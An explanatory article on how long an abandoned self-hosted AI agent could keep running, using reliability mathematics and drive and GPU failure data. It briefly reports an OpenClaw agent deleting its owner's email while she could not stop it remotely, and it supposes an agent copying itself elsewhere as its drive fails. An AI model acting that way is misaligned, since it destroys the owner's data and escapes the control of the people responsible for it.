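# Hardware failure and power loss as limits on how long an untended self-hosted AI agent can run

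## What counts as survival, and how it is calculated

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little or no supervision, such as reading messages, searching the web, running other programs and reporting back. Many people self-host their agents, meaning they run them on their own computers, often day and night. If the owner dies, moves away or forgets about the agent, the computer keeps running until a part fails, it does not restart after a power cut, or somebody unplugs it. Reliability engineers have standard methods for estimating how long that takes.

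In *I Fired My Cloud Server and Moved My AI Agent*, vinoth12940 describes a self-hosted agent called Hermes. Every day it sends its owner a digest of AI news at noon and a stock-market briefing at 12:45, both over Telegram, and twice a week it writes and publishes a blog article. Hermes used to run on a rented server in Europe for $20 a month. It now runs on a mini PC under a desk, which draws about 15 watts at idle and costs roughly $1.50 a month in electricity. The owner configured every service to restart after a crash, added a script that checks on them every two minutes, and set the PC to switch itself on when power returns. If the owner died tonight, Hermes would keep sending briefings and publishing articles for as long as the mini PC worked.

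Setups like this spread fast. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers, came out in November 2025, and Krebs on Security (2026) described its adoption as rapid by the following March. The Next Web's *Claude AI agents are driving record Mac mini demand* (2026) put it at about 247,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Mayo (2026), in *Apple says supply constraints for Mac mini and Mac Studio to persist*, reported that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, attributed higher than expected demand for both desktops to customers who wanted them for AI and agents. The chip maker AMD also advertises "agent computers" that sit in a home or office and run agents full-time (*Agent Computers*, 2026), though this is marketing and shows only what AMD thinks it can sell.

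Nobody has a good count of the agents running in homes. Internet scans find only machines that accept outside connections, and OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) found 21,639 exposed copies on 31 January 2026, while *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites a report of more than 500,000 in late March. Most of the copies that such scans find are probably not in homes. In *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, 98.6 percent of the exposed copies ran on commercial hosting, and only 20 were on internet service providers' networks.

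The evidence on where agents are hosted is more mixed for Ollama, a program that runs language models on the user's own hardware. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, recorded 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts over 293 days. One classification put 56 percent of them on fixed-access telecom networks, which include household internet providers, while another put 32 percent on telecom and residential networks. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) followed 152,137 addresses over a year and describes the pattern as cloud-hosted. There are enough home agents to affect Apple's stock, but the scans do not provide a total.

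### What stops an agent for good

An agent's language model can run on a different computer from the agent program. A remote-model machine runs only the program and sends requests over the internet to a model that a company hosts. For example, The Next Web described a Mac mini belonging to Tyler Cadwell, who sells engraved glassware in Arizona, that runs OpenClaw and calls models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A local-model machine runs both the program and the model, usually with a graphics card for the model. A remote-model machine does not need a graphics card, so it has one fewer part that runs hot under heavy load and can fail.

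Some machines can run a local model without a separate graphics card, because Apple's desktop chips and the AMD chips in Agent Computers combine the graphics processor with the main processor. The owner of Hermes does not say where the agent's language model runs. The command that copied the agent to the mini PC left out the folder for LM Studio, a program for running models locally, which suggests, but does not confirm, that the model is hosted.

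How long an agent survives also depends on where its machine is. A home machine relies on household electricity and is exposed to the room's dust and heat. A colocated machine also belongs to the agent's owner, but it sits in a rented rack in a data center, where the operator supplies power, cooling and a network connection for a fee. The server that Hermes left behind belonged instead to a hosting company, which could replace its parts, so an agent abandoned there depends far more on the bill being paid than on any piece of hardware.

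"Untended" here means that nobody repairs, restarts, cleans or replaces anything. An agent survives as long as it is running or will run again without anybody's help. If the power fails for six hours and the PC then boots and starts the agent, the outage was an interruption. If the drive that holds the operating system fails, the failure is terminal, even if a technician could fix it in an afternoon. The same event can be an interruption or a terminal failure, depending on the setup. A power cut is an interruption for Hermes but a terminal failure for an otherwise identical PC whose firmware keeps it off until someone presses the power button. A dead graphics card ends a local-model agent, but a remote-model agent on the same computer may carry on if the computer still boots without the card.

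Interruptions are common. The roughly 5,000 Ollama hosts that SentinelLABS singled out for high capability and availability still averaged 87 percent uptime. SentinelLABS also inferred that residential and telecom hosts mostly ran intermittently, so home computers running local models are often not left on all the time. The survival estimates cover only machines that were running around the clock when the owner disappeared.

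Unplugging the machine also ends the agent's run. Krebs on Security recounts how Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, could not stop her OpenClaw agent from her phone while it was deleting her email, and had to run to her Mac mini. She knew where the computer was and what it was doing. With an untended machine, nobody is in that position until a relative, landlord or cleaner finds it.

All the estimates generously assume that the software, the internet connection and access to the model keep working. Cadwell pays a few hundred dollars a month for model access, and payments from a dead customer's bank card eventually stop. Accounts also lapse, companies withdraw old models, and household internet contracts end. Excluding these failures isolates the effects of the hardware and the power supply, but it makes every estimated lifespan an upper limit.

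### Hazard rate, survival function and median life

Engineers treat repairable systems differently from non-repairable populations. *Assessing Product Reliability*, published by the US standards institute NIST, explains that in a non-repairable population, failed units drop out permanently and the original members dwindle until none remain. Abandoned machines fit that description, and the mathematics for them is fairly simple.

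The survival function, S(t), is the probability that a unit still works at time t. The hazard rate is the rate at which the units still working fail. If 1,000 machines are still running at the start of a month and five stop for good during it, the hazard rate is 0.5 percent a month, or about 6 percent a year, however many had stopped earlier.

The hazard rate determines the survival function. Add up the hazard from the start until time t, call the total H(t), and

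S(t) = e^(−H(t)).

IEEE's *Hazard Function* draws the consequence that anyone who knows the hazard at all times can recover the whole distribution of failure times. The simplest case is a hazard rate that never changes, with the symbol λ. In each short interval Δ a fraction λΔ of the remaining units fails and 1 − λΔ survives. Multiplying that fraction by itself once for every interval up to time t gives, as the intervals shrink,

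S(t) = e^(−λt).

The median life is the time by which half the units have failed. Setting e^(−λt) = 1/2 gives t = ln 2 / λ, or about 0.69/λ. The mean life is 1/λ, which is longer because a few units last a very long time and raise the average. Only 37 percent of units reach the mean life. The following values are calculated from these formulas.

| Hazard rate (per year) | Working after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Median life |
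|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 90% | 82% | 35 years |
| 5% | 95% | 78% | 61% | 14 years |
| 10% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 6.9 years |
| 20% | 82% | 37% | 14% | 3.5 years |
| 50% | 61% | 8% | 0.7% | 1.4 years |

If the hazard rate is constant, a ten-year-old unit that still works is as likely to survive another year as a new one. This assumption is reasonable for failures caused by random outside events, such as lightning strikes, but poor for parts that wear out, such as fan bearings.

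Published failure records usually give the annualized failure rate (AFR), which is the number of failures divided by the unit-years of operation, as a percentage. Backblaze, a storage company, logs the state of every drive in its data centers every day. In *What 10 Years of Drive Stats Data Can Tell Us*, Backblaze's Andy Klein (2023) calculates the AFR for the second quarter of 2023. The company's drives ran for 21,408,175 drive-days that quarter, and 1,339 of them failed. Dividing the drive-days by 365 gives about 58,650 drive-years, so the AFR was 2.28 percent. Counting drive-days rather than drives accounts for drives added or removed during the quarter.

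An AFR is an estimate of λ, while the chance that a given unit fails within a year is 1 − e^(−λ). The difference is negligible at an AFR of 2.28 percent, where the chance is 2.26 percent, but at an AFR of 50 percent the chance is only 39 percent. NIST also uses "AFR" for the average failure rate over any interval.

### Adding the parts together

Engineers call a computer a series system because it stops when any one of its necessary parts stops. The probability that it still works is the product of the parts' survival functions, and because those functions are exponentials, the hazard rates add. For example, four parts with invented hazard rates of 1, 2, 3 and 4 percent a year give the machine a hazard rate of 10 percent a year and a median life of 6.9 years, whereas the least reliable part alone would have a median life of 17 years.

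Repeated events such as power cuts can be added to the same sum of hazard rates. If cuts arrive at a steady average rate and each has a probability p of stopping the agent permanently, their hazard rate is the average number of cuts per year times p. One cut a year with a 5 percent chance of no restart adds as much as a part with a hazard rate of 5 percent a year.

According to NIST, the rule assumes that the parts fail independently of one another, at least until the first failure, and that the first failure stops the system. Real machines violate both assumptions. A voltage surge may destroy the power supply and the motherboard together, and if the failure records for each part include that surge, the sum counts one event twice and overstates the machine's failure rate. When a fan fails, the sum understates the failure rate, because the computer may keep running at a higher temperature,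 which raises the hazard rates of the remaining parts.

NIST gives a formula for the size of that effect, the Arrhenius model, which engineers use for failures caused by chemical reactions or the slow migration of material inside electronics. The result depends on the activation energy of the process, which is typically between 0.3 and 1.5 electron volts. At 0.5 electron volts, a rise from 40 to 50 °C makes such failures arrive about 1.8 times as fast. A failure rate measured in an air-conditioned data center therefore probably understates how often the same part would fail in a warm, dusty cupboard.

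Redundant parts help less than one might expect when nobody replaces the ones that fail. Two mirrored drives form a parallel system, meaning that either one can keep the machine going. If the drives have a constant hazard rate and the first to fail is not replaced, the pair's mean life is only one and a half times that of a single drive. Mirroring helps far more in a data center, where a technician replaces the dead drive before the other one fails.

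### The bathtub curve

The constant hazard rate is an approximation. The standard theory of when it holds is the bathtub curve, which describes how a product's hazard rate changes with age. The rate falls steeply during the early-failure period, which NIST says lasts several weeks to a few months, as units with manufacturing defects fail. It then stays roughly constant for a long period, while the remaining units fail from various causes. Finally, it rises during the wear-out period as materials degrade.

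NIST reports that people have repeatedly found this shape in failure records for both mechanical and electronic products. But the general curve can't be used to predict whether a particular drive or power supply will begin to wear out at four years or at fourteen, and a given product may have hardly any early peak. Determining either requires failure records for that product.

An abandoned machine has usually been in use for some time before its owner disappears. If it was already a years old, the chance that it runs for another t years is S(a + t) / S(a), where S(x) is the chance that a new machine lasts at least x years. With a constant hazard rate, a cancels out and age makes no difference. Otherwise age matters a good deal, since a two-year-old PC has survived the period of early failures but is two years closer to wearing out. Owners normally replace a computer because it has become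 slow or unfashionable, often while it still works. Nobody replaces an abandoned machine, so it keeps running into the ages for which failure records are scarcest.

### Failure rates and lifespans

A failure rate applies to drives of about the age observed, so its reciprocal is not a lifespan, though people often treat it as one. Klein's figures for the second quarter of 2023 include 883 Seagate drives of 6 terabytes, of which three failed in 80,411 drive-days, an AFR of 1.36 percent. The reciprocal is about 73 years, and the formula for median life gives 51, but nobody should expect one of these drives to last that long. They were about eight years old on average, and Backblaze's records went back only to April 2013. The AFR describes how often drives of roughly that age failed during three months, and it can't be used to predict failures among drives aged 20, let alone 73. Similarly, if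 one in a thousand people aged thirty dies within the year, the reciprocal is a thousand years, which no one would take for a life expectancy.

The reciprocal might be far off, depending on how drives wear out. Suppose the hazard rate stays at 1.36 percent a year until a drive is ten years old, then doubles every two years (these numbers are invented). The median life would be about 18 years, compared with 51 if the rate never rose. Both cases have the same failure rate for the first ten years, so nobody could tell them apart from a decade of data.

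The later years are missing because drives leave the records before they grow old. By mid-2023 Backblaze had no 1, 1.5, 2 or 3 terabyte drives in service, and any that had not failed had been removed for other reasons. Statisticians call a drive's lifetime censored if the drive is withdrawn in working order or is still running when the study ends, because the lifetime is then known only to be at least as long as the time observed. The AFR handles this correctly for the ages it covers, since its denominator counts every day of service whether or not the drive later failed, but it cannot be calculated for ages at which no drives remained.

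The reciprocal of the annualized failure rate (AFR) greatly overestimates a drive's lifespan, but the average age of failed drives greatly underestimates it, because that average leaves out censored drives (those still working). Across all models, Backblaze's failed drives had lasted two and a half years on average. Among its 4-terabyte drives, the 6,098 that failed averaged just over three years, while the 34,614 still working averaged seven. Failed 16-terabyte drives averaged ten months, mainly because Backblaze had not owned drives of that size for long.

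The same problem is worse in scans of exposed agents, which can't show why a host disappeared. SentinelLABS saw 36 percent of its Ollama hosts exactly once. Those hosts may have failed, but their owners may equally have closed the port or switched the computer off for the night, or the internet provider may have given them a new address. *Ollama in the Wild* found that addresses changed rapidly while the overall pattern of software and networks stayed stable. Neither study can be used to work out how long a machine lasts.

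Small failure counts add a separate uncertainty. NIST points out that the precision of a failure rate depends on the number of failures and hardly at all on the number of units observed. With only three failures, the usual 95 percent interval for the true rate of those Seagate drives runs from about 0.3 to 4 percent. Over its whole time at Backblaze, the same model had 99 recorded failures and an AFR of 0.90 percent.

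Manufacturers often quote reliability as mean time between failures (MTBF), in hours. Under a constant hazard rate λ, MTBF is 1/λ converted to hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so an annualized failure rate (AFR) of 1.36 percent corresponds to an MTBF of about 644,000 hours, and an MTBF of one million hours corresponds to an AFR of 0.88 percent. A million hours is 114 years, but a manufacturer could get that figure from a six-week test by running 1,000 units for 1,000 hours each and seeing one failure.

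An affordable test of a very reliable part at normal temperature may produce no failures. NIST describes the usual remedy, which is to test at much higher stress and convert the result back to normal conditions with a model such as Arrhenius, so the final figure depends partly on the model. Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* recommends the exponential formula for constant failure rates, as in the "normal life" part of the bathtub curve. During that period, the hazard rate is the reciprocal of the MTBF and can be added to the rates of the other parts to get a rate for the whole machine. The MTBF does not indicate when that period ends.

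## How often drives fail

An untended agent cannot outlast the drive that holds its operating system, program and files. A hard drive records data magnetically on spinning platters, while a solid-state drive (SSD) stores it in flash memory chips and has no moving parts. Most agent machines boot from an SSD, because mini PCs and recent desktops nearly always come with one. However, the best public record of drive failures, from Backblaze, mostly covers hard drives. Many older desktops and home servers still use hard drives, and Backblaze has run some of its own for about ten years, far longer than the period covered by any comparable published figures for SSDs.

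### What Backblaze counts as a failure

According to Backblaze's report for the third quarter of 2025, a program on each of its storage servers collects the drives' SMART readings every few minutes. These are figures a drive keeps about its own condition, such as its hours of operation and the number of places it can't read. The company compiles the readings into a daily log for each drive, identified by serial number. It counts a drive as failed if the drive disappears from the logs and has not come back by the end of the quarter. Because a loose cable can also make a drive disappear, Backblaze checks the missing serial numbers against the data centers' work tickets, and a ticket to replace the drive confirms the failure.

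Backblaze counts some drives as failed even though they still spin. Its main reason for replacing a drive is that the drive can no longer read some of its data, even with error correction. Klein (2021), in *Facts Figures and Insights from 250000 Hard Drives*, showed a work ticket with instructions to replace a 12-terabyte drive as a precaution. The drive had run for 23,422 hours, or about two years and eight months, and had logged 266 uncorrectable errors. In an abandoned machine, nobody would have replaced it. The agent could have run for months if the damaged areas held old photographs, or crashed the next day if they held part of the operating system. Backblaze's count can therefore include drives that don't meet the definition of terminal failure used for agents.

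Routine maintenance can also raise a drive model's reported failure rate. One 16-terabyte Toshiba model had an annualized failure rate of 16.95 percent in the third quarter of 2025, mostly because staff had removed drives to update their firmware. The rate was 4.14 percent the following quarter.

The opposite error affects brand-new drives. The program detects a missing drive only if it logged that drive the day before, so a drive that dies on its first day never enters the data. In its first-quarter report, Backblaze (2026) acknowledged that it had probably always under-reported these failures. This hardly matters for an abandoned agent, because its drive had already survived its first day when the owner disappeared.

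### Failure rates in 2025 and 2026

Backblaze recorded 4,317 drive failures in 115,638,676 drive-days in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloud storage company releases its 2025 hard drive reliability report*. That is about 316,800 drive-years, so the annualized failure rate was 1.36 percent. Backblaze reported a rate of 1.55 percent for the previous year. The same calculation reproduces the company's published rates for 2026.

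| Period | Drive-days | Failures | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 115,638,676 | 4,317 | 1.36% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 30,203,180 | 1,030 | 1.24% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 31,553,350 | 1,498 | 1.73% |
| Lifetime, to March 2026 | 529,968,464 | 20,212 | 1.39% |

Backblaze's lifetime rate covers only the models that the company still owns in sufficient numbers, so it partly depends on which drives were recently retired. The rate rose from 1.30 to 1.39 percent in the first quarter of 2026, even though drives failed at an annual rate of only 1.24 percent that quarter. A quarter with a below-average failure rate can't raise the lifetime average, so the rise must have come from a change in the list of models. The last of the 4-terabyte drives dropped off the list that quarter, and Klein had reported a lifetime AFR of just 0.42 percent for one of those models in 2023.

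*Q2 2026 Drive Stats* (Doyle, 2026) called the second quarter's failure rate of 1.73 percent the highest in quite a while. There were 468 more failures than in the first quarter, and three models account for just over half of the increase. They are a 12-terabyte HGST (average age 7.0 years), an 8-terabyte Seagate (8.7 years) and a 14-terabyte Toshiba (5.6 years). Age appears to matter across the rest of the fleet too. The next table groups the 31 models in Doyle's report by average age, with the failure rate recalculated for each group.

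| Average age of model | Models | Drive-days | Failures | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 years | 10 | 12,250,727 | 333 | 0.99% |
| 3 to 5 years | 9 | 8,213,919 | 342 | 1.52% |
| 5 to 7 years | 9 | 9,261,861 | 652 | 2.57% |
| Over 7 years | 3 | 1,826,843 | 171 | 3.42% |

This pattern comes from a single quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, models averaging over seven years old had 75 failures in about two million drive-days, an annualized failure rate of only 1.36 percent. Differences between models also affect the groups' results. The 12-terabyte HGST accounted for 180 of the 652 failures in the group aged five to seven years, and its average age of 83.8 months was just under the group's 84-month limit.

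Failure rates vary much more between models than between age groups. In the second quarter of 2026, three models had no failures, while a 10-terabyte Seagate had an AFR of 9.33 percent. Some of this variation is chance. The 10-terabyte figure comes from 22 failures, so the true rate could plausibly be about 6 to 14 percent. One of the models with no failures, a 12-terabyte Seagate, ran for only 268 drive-years that quarter, and its lifetime AFR is 1.27 percent.

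But the lifetime figures, which rest on hundreds of failures, also differ greatly. At Backblaze, one 16-terabyte Seagate model has a lifetime failure rate of 0.68 percent a year, and one 14-terabyte Seagate model has a rate of 5.78 percent. If those rates held for ten years, 93 percent of the first model would survive and 56 percent of the second. Most owners of home machines don't know whether the drive model they bought has a high or low failure rate.

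A drive's brand is only a rough guide to its reliability. Siemroth and Park (2026), in *Are There Manufacturer Differences in Hard-Drive Reliability?*, compared manufacturers using Backblaze's data while holding constant the drives' age, capacity, physical format and temperature. Raw AFRs can mislead because Backblaze bought from different manufacturers in different years, so one brand's drives may be much older than another's. After the adjustment, HGST drives failed at about 41 percent of Seagate's rate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Peer-reviewed study of 443,000 Backblaze hard drives ranks HGST most reliable*, Western Digital drives failed at about 52 percent of Seagate's rate and Toshiba drives at 107 percent. Toshiba's monthly failure rate more than quadrupled once its drives had been in service for 60 months. Averages over the early years therefore don't reliably predict how a Toshiba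 drive will do in an abandoned machine, where nobody replaces it at five years.

### Failure by age

Backblaze has calculated drive failure rates by age three times, in 2013, 2021 and 2025. Backblaze's *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?* describes the method, which groups every recorded drive-day by the drive's age in quarters of a year, then calculates an annualized failure rate (AFR) for each age. These rates estimate how the hazard rate changes as a drive gets older.

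In the 2013 analysis, the failure rate peaked at 13.73 percent, when drives were about three years and three months old. The 2021 peak was similar, at 14.24 percent, but came at seven years and nine months. The 2025 peak was only 4.25 percent and came at ten years and three months. In the 2025 analysis, drives in their first year failed at about 1.3 percent a year, so the early peak of the bathtub curve had almost disappeared.

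In the second quarter of 2026, models with an average age under three years accounted for 22 percent of Backblaze's drive failures. This contradicts the claim in Engadget's *A sample of over 5,000 drives reveals one problem with new HDDs* (2026) that nearly half of failed drives fail in their first year.

*The Bathtub Curve* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) suggests a commercial reason for the improvement. Manufacturers typically guarantee data-center drives for five years, and each failure in that period costs them money, so they have worked to prevent early failures and delay wear-out past the fifth year. They have much less reason to prevent failures in the eighth year. The guarantee on a cheap desktop drive often lasts only two or three years, and an abandoned machine may keep running long after that.

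A rough estimate from the 2025 curve is that about four in five drives would still work after ten years. According to DSHR's Blog, the curve shows an average AFR of about 1.6 percent over the first five years, and under 3 percent at every age up to ten. Five years at 1.6 percent and five at 3 percent add up to a total hazard of 0.23, so the share of drives that survive is e^(−0.23), or 0.79. The actual share would be slightly higher, since the rate is below 3 percent for much of the second five years.

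The median lifetime is far less certain because it lies beyond the data. If the hazard rate stayed at 4.25 percent a year after the tenth year, half the drives would have failed by about year 21. If it jumped to 14 percent, as high as the earlier peaks, half would have failed by about year 13.

Even the ten-year figure is uncertain, because the 2025 curve combines drives of different ages instead of following one group over time. Its ten-year-old drives entered service around 2015 and its one-year-old drives around 2024, and the newer ones may age differently. The curve also includes fewer drives at older ages, so a handful of failures can produce a spike near the end.

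The drives also changed between the analyses. In 2013 Backblaze mostly used consumer drives, many of them taken out of external drive cases. The company acknowledges that removing them could have damaged some. The lower peaks may be due to better drives or to better buying and handling.

Drive retirement is probably the largest problem with these failure rates. Of the 443,156 drives Siemroth and Park studied, Tom's Hardware reports that 146,943 (about a third) left the data without failing, mostly because Backblaze was moving to larger drives. Random retirements would not bias the rates, but Backblaze also retires models because they are causing problems.

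Backblaze removes troublesome models, so the drives that remain in its data at nine or ten years may be unusually good ones. In the fourth quarter of 2025, the annualized failure rate of an 8-terabyte HGST model rose to 10.29 percent, when the drives were about seven and a half years old. Technicians ruled out temperature and suspected vibration, and given the drives' age, Backblaze decided to move their data onto other drives. None of the remaining 1,026 failed in the next quarter. By the second quarter of 2026, the model no longer appeared in the published table, which includes only models with more than 100 drives. In abandoned machines, those drives would have kept running, and some would probably have failed.

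### From the data center to the home

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Backblaze described its published failure rates as "the function of people actively managing failure and risk". That quarter it was investigating a drive model with two mechanical faults, one affecting writing and the other affecting drives when they lost power and restarted. Staff stopped sending new data to the affected groups of drives, kept them in reserve and switched them off and on less often. The model's failure rate rose only slightly, but a drive in an abandoned PC would get none of this attention.

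Data centers are also cooler and steadier than most homes. Siemroth and Park found some evidence that temperature and position in the data center affect a drive's reliability. In the earlier Arrhenius example, parts running 10 °C hotter failed about 1.8 times as fast. Hard drives may not follow that pattern closely because they are mechanical, but doubling the failure rate is a reasonable pessimistic assumption.

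Backblaze tests drives before putting them into service, which removes some of the worst ones. A home drive doesn't get this test, but it has usually outlasted the period of early failures by the time its owner disappears.

A home may be easier on a drive in other ways. A typical agent reads and writes little data, while a storage server handles the files of many customers, but it is unclear how much difference this makes. Under a light load, the arm that moves across the platters does so less often, but the motor and bearings turn just as long if the drive spins around the clock. A single drive in a desktop also isn't exposed to vibration from dozens of other drives, which is the suspected cause of the trouble with the 8-terabyte HGST model.

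Consumer drives do not seem to be much less reliable than business drives. Backblaze saw little difference when it tested both kinds in its own data centers. Its failure rates for two 8-terabyte Seagate models also support this. In the second quarter of 2026, the desktop version had an AFR of 2.46 percent at an average age of nine and a half years, while the data-center version had 3.44 percent at just under nine. The comparison is imperfect because Backblaze was retiring the desktop drives at the time. Their number fell by about 2,000 between the two quarterly reports, and only 38 of them failed in the second quarter.

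Doubling the 2025 failure rates at every age, as a pessimistic assumption, gives a hazard rate of about 3.2 percent a year for the first five years and at most 6 percent a year for the next five. About 63 percent of new drives would then last ten years, compared with 79 percent at Backblaze's own rates. The worst models would do worse. Backblaze once defended buying Seagate drives that failed more often than HGST's by saying that they were cheaper, easier to get and had over an 80 percent chance of lasting six years. An 80 percent survival rate after six years corresponds to a constant hazard rate of about 3.7 percent a year, close to the doubled estimate.

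Those figures assume a new drive, which has an 85 percent chance of surviving its first five years. If the hard drive is already five years old when the machine is abandoned, the doubled rates give it about a 74 percent chance of lasting five more.

### Solid-state drives

Backblaze's SSDs are a closer match for most agent machines because they do similar work. The company uses them as boot drives, which start up its storage servers and hold log and temporary files that the servers write and delete every day. Backblaze started using SSDs this way in late 2018 and had 2,200 by the end of 2021. Backblaze's *The SSD Edition* (2022) gave them a cumulative annualized failure rate of 1.07 percent, compared with 1.40 percent for its hard drives.

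The oldest SSDs had been running for little more than three years, and many of the hard drives for much longer, so the figures don't show that SSDs are a quarter less likely to fail. The quarterly failure rate for SSDs also reached about 3 percent several times. Of three older SSD models that Backblaze examined separately, one had some early failures and then failed less often, while the other two had only recently begun to fail. Those recent failures could have been the start of wear-out or a few months of bad luck. In 2023, Klein showed a slide that listed SSDs as better on speed and electricity use but had three question marks for reliability. The headline failure rates in the 2026 reports exclude boot drives, of which Doyle counted 3,881 in the second quarter.

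Larger studies exist, but they also concern professionally managed drives. *Flash Reliability in Production* (Schroeder, Lagisetty and Merchant, 2016) examined ten models of flash drive that Google had used over six years. Depending on the model, Google replaced roughly 4 to 10 percent of the drives within four years, or a hazard rate of about 1.0 to 2.6 percent a year. That was lower than the replacement rates other studies had reported for hard drives. However, 20 to 63 percent of the flash drives had at least one uncorrectable error in the same four-year period, so a drive could lose data without failing outright.

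*A Study of SSD Reliability in Large Scale Enterprise Storage Deployments* (Maneas et al., 2020) covered about 1.4 million drives in NetApp storage systems and found that customers replaced an average of 0.22 percent of them a year.

The tenfold gap between the lowest and highest of these rates probably reflects differences in the drives, their workloads and what each company treated as a reason for replacement. Home SSDs are usually cheaper than NetApp's, and nobody monitors them. A hazard rate of 1 to 2 percent a year for the first five years would fit both Backblaze's and Google's records and leave 90 to 95 percent of SSDs working after five years. There is little evidence about later years because the public data contain few SSDs older than five. SSDs have no bearings to wear out, but their electronics age.

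An SSD's memory cells wear out gradually as the computer writes to them, and the drive keeps an estimate of how much life they have left. Its controller, the chip that keeps track of where everything is stored, can fail without warning. The computer may then no longer detect the drive, even if the memory cells are fine. Engadget, citing Backblaze's data, reports that 30 percent of the hard drives that failed also did so without warning.

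A warning that a drive is failing gives an owner time to copy the files and replace the drive. On an untended machine, the drive may report for a year that it is nearly worn out, and nothing changes unless somebody has programmed the agent to act on the report. Even then, the agent can't fit a new drive, so it could at most write less data or copy itself elsewhere.

Faulty firmware can also stop many drives at about the same age. In 2019 Hewlett Packard Enterprise warned customers that some of its SSDs would fail after 32,768 hours of operation (about three years and nine months) unless they installed an update. These were server drives, and such faults are rare. But if a popular home model had one, an attentive owner could install the fix, while abandoned machines of the same age would stop within weeks of one another. Estimates based on average failure rates would not predict this, because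 they assume that drives fail independently.

### Write endurance

Manufacturers usually state an SSD's endurance in terabytes written (TBW), the amount of data the computer can write before the warranty runs out. A common rating for a 1-terabyte consumer drive is 600 TBW. An agent that writes w terabytes per day would reach that rating in 600/w days.

| Data written per day | Time to reach 600 TB |
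|---|---|
| 5 GB | 329 years |
| 50 GB | 33 years |
| 329 GB | 5 years |
| 1 TB | 1.6 years |

An ordinary remote-model agent should write well under 50 GB a day. For example, the script that checks on Hermes's services runs 720 times a day. If each check added a kilobyte to a log, the script would write less than a megabyte a day. Messages, search results and web pages add more, but reaching 50 GB a day would take an average of about 0.6 megabytes a second. At that rate, the drive's other parts would very probably fail before its memory cells wore out.

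A machine can write a terabyte a day, or almost 12 megabytes every second, but usually only when something is badly configured. At that rate it would fill a 1-terabyte drive within a day, so it must be overwriting or deleting most of what it writes. The most likely cause is swapping, in which a computer that has run out of memory uses the drive as a slow substitute. A machine running a local model with too little memory could swap heavily around the clock. Loading the model from the drive mainly involves reading, which causes very little wear, and a large model that stays in memory doesn't need to be loaded again until the next restart.

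Small drives wear out sooner because endurance ratings usually rise with capacity. A 250-gigabyte drive from the same product line might be rated for 150 TBW, which it would reach in about eight years at 50 GB a day and in five months at a terabyte a day. Cheap mini PCs often have drives of about that size, and some manufacturers give no rating. A nearly full drive also wears faster, because flash memory can only be erased in large blocks. The controller has to keep moving old data to free up space, so the memory cells receive more writes than the computer sends.

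A drive can keep working past its TBW rating, which is a warranty limit that manufacturers set with a margin. Schroeder and colleagues found that error rates in Google's drives rose gradually with wear and did not jump when a drive passed its rated number of write cycles. Some drives eventually become read-only. An agent might run briefly on such a drive, but it would soon stop working properly because most operating systems and agent programs need to save files. Survival estimates can reasonably ignore write wear on a decent SSD that is lightly written, and treat it as the main threat to the drive in a machine that swaps constantly.

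Some people run agents on a Raspberry Pi or a similar small board computer, which often boots from a microSD card. These cards also use flash memory, but they have simpler controllers and fewer spare cells than SSDs, and most have no published write rating. If a 32 GB card could withstand 1,000 complete rewrites (an invented but plausible number), it could absorb 32 TB, enough for about 21 months at 50 GB a day or 17 years at 5 GB a day. Frequent small log entries could make both figures several times shorter, because the card may have to rewrite a large block to save a few bytes. Cards sold for security cameras last longer, but their makers often state endurance in hours of video recording, which is hard to convert to an agent's workload. No public record comparable to Backblaze's covers SD cards, so the failure rate of 1 to 2 percent a year estimated for SSDs should not be applied to them.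 A board that boots from a card probably has a shorter life than a mini PC, unless its owner moved the system to an SSD or greatly reduced the number of writes.

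## How long graphics cards last

Unlike a remote-model machine, a local-model machine usually needs a graphics card. The card carries a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once, and its own memory, fans and power circuits. No well-known dataset follows each consumer graphics card until it fails or leaves service, as Backblaze's logs do for drives. The cards are spread across millions of homes, and many owners replace them with faster ones while they still work. The available figures come from a company that sells new workstations and from operators of large computing clusters, and each source covers only part of a home card's life.

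### New cards

Puget Systems, which builds workstations to order, publishes failure rates for the parts it uses. In its report on 2025, the most reliable consumer cards were Nvidia's own Founders Edition models, with a failure rate of 0.25 percent, compared with 0.40 percent for ASUS cards and 0.45 percent for PNY cards. In the previous year's report, the average across all its graphics cards was 0.68 percent.

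Puget counts the cards that fail its own tests before a workstation ships and those that customers report later, and appears to give the total as a share of the cards it sold. These are not annual rates, because a card sold in January had eleven months to fail by the end of the year, while one sold in December had a few weeks. Backblaze avoids this problem by dividing failures by days of service.

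Most of the 2024 failures happened after delivery, so between 0.34 and 0.68 percent of the cards failed in customers' hands. If Puget sold cards at a steady pace, the average card had been in use for about six months by the end of December, which gives a rough annual rate of 0.7 to 1.4 percent. The true rate would be lower if some of the failed cards dated from earlier years.

Puget avoids brands that have disappointed it, so its failure rates are probably lower than the industry's. But it also counts some faults that an ordinary buyer might not consider failures. The 2025 report covers only parts that Puget was still putting into new computers that year, so most of the cards were young, and their failure rates are weak evidence of how often cards fail in their sixth year.

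A single model can be much less reliable than other new cards from the same manufacturer. In 2025, Puget had four failures among Nvidia's Ada generation of professional cards and one among the newer Blackwell generation, excluding the high-wattage RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition. Puget called that model a "glaring exception" but published neither its failure rate nor a cause.

### Titan's older GPUs

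The best evidence on older GPUs comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran from 2012 to 2019. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) published the failure records of its 18,688 GPUs in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*. In *SSH-Net*, Min, Wang and Chen (2026) used the Titan data, which they described as popular in research on GPU reliability, to test a new method of predicting failures.

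*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers the 19,319 GPUs installed in the Titan supercomputer before 2016. Of these, 4,220 (22 percent) failed. The first failure was a double-bit error in 3,093 cases and an off-the-bus failure in 1,127. The remaining 15,099 lifetimes were censored, meaning that no failure was observed.

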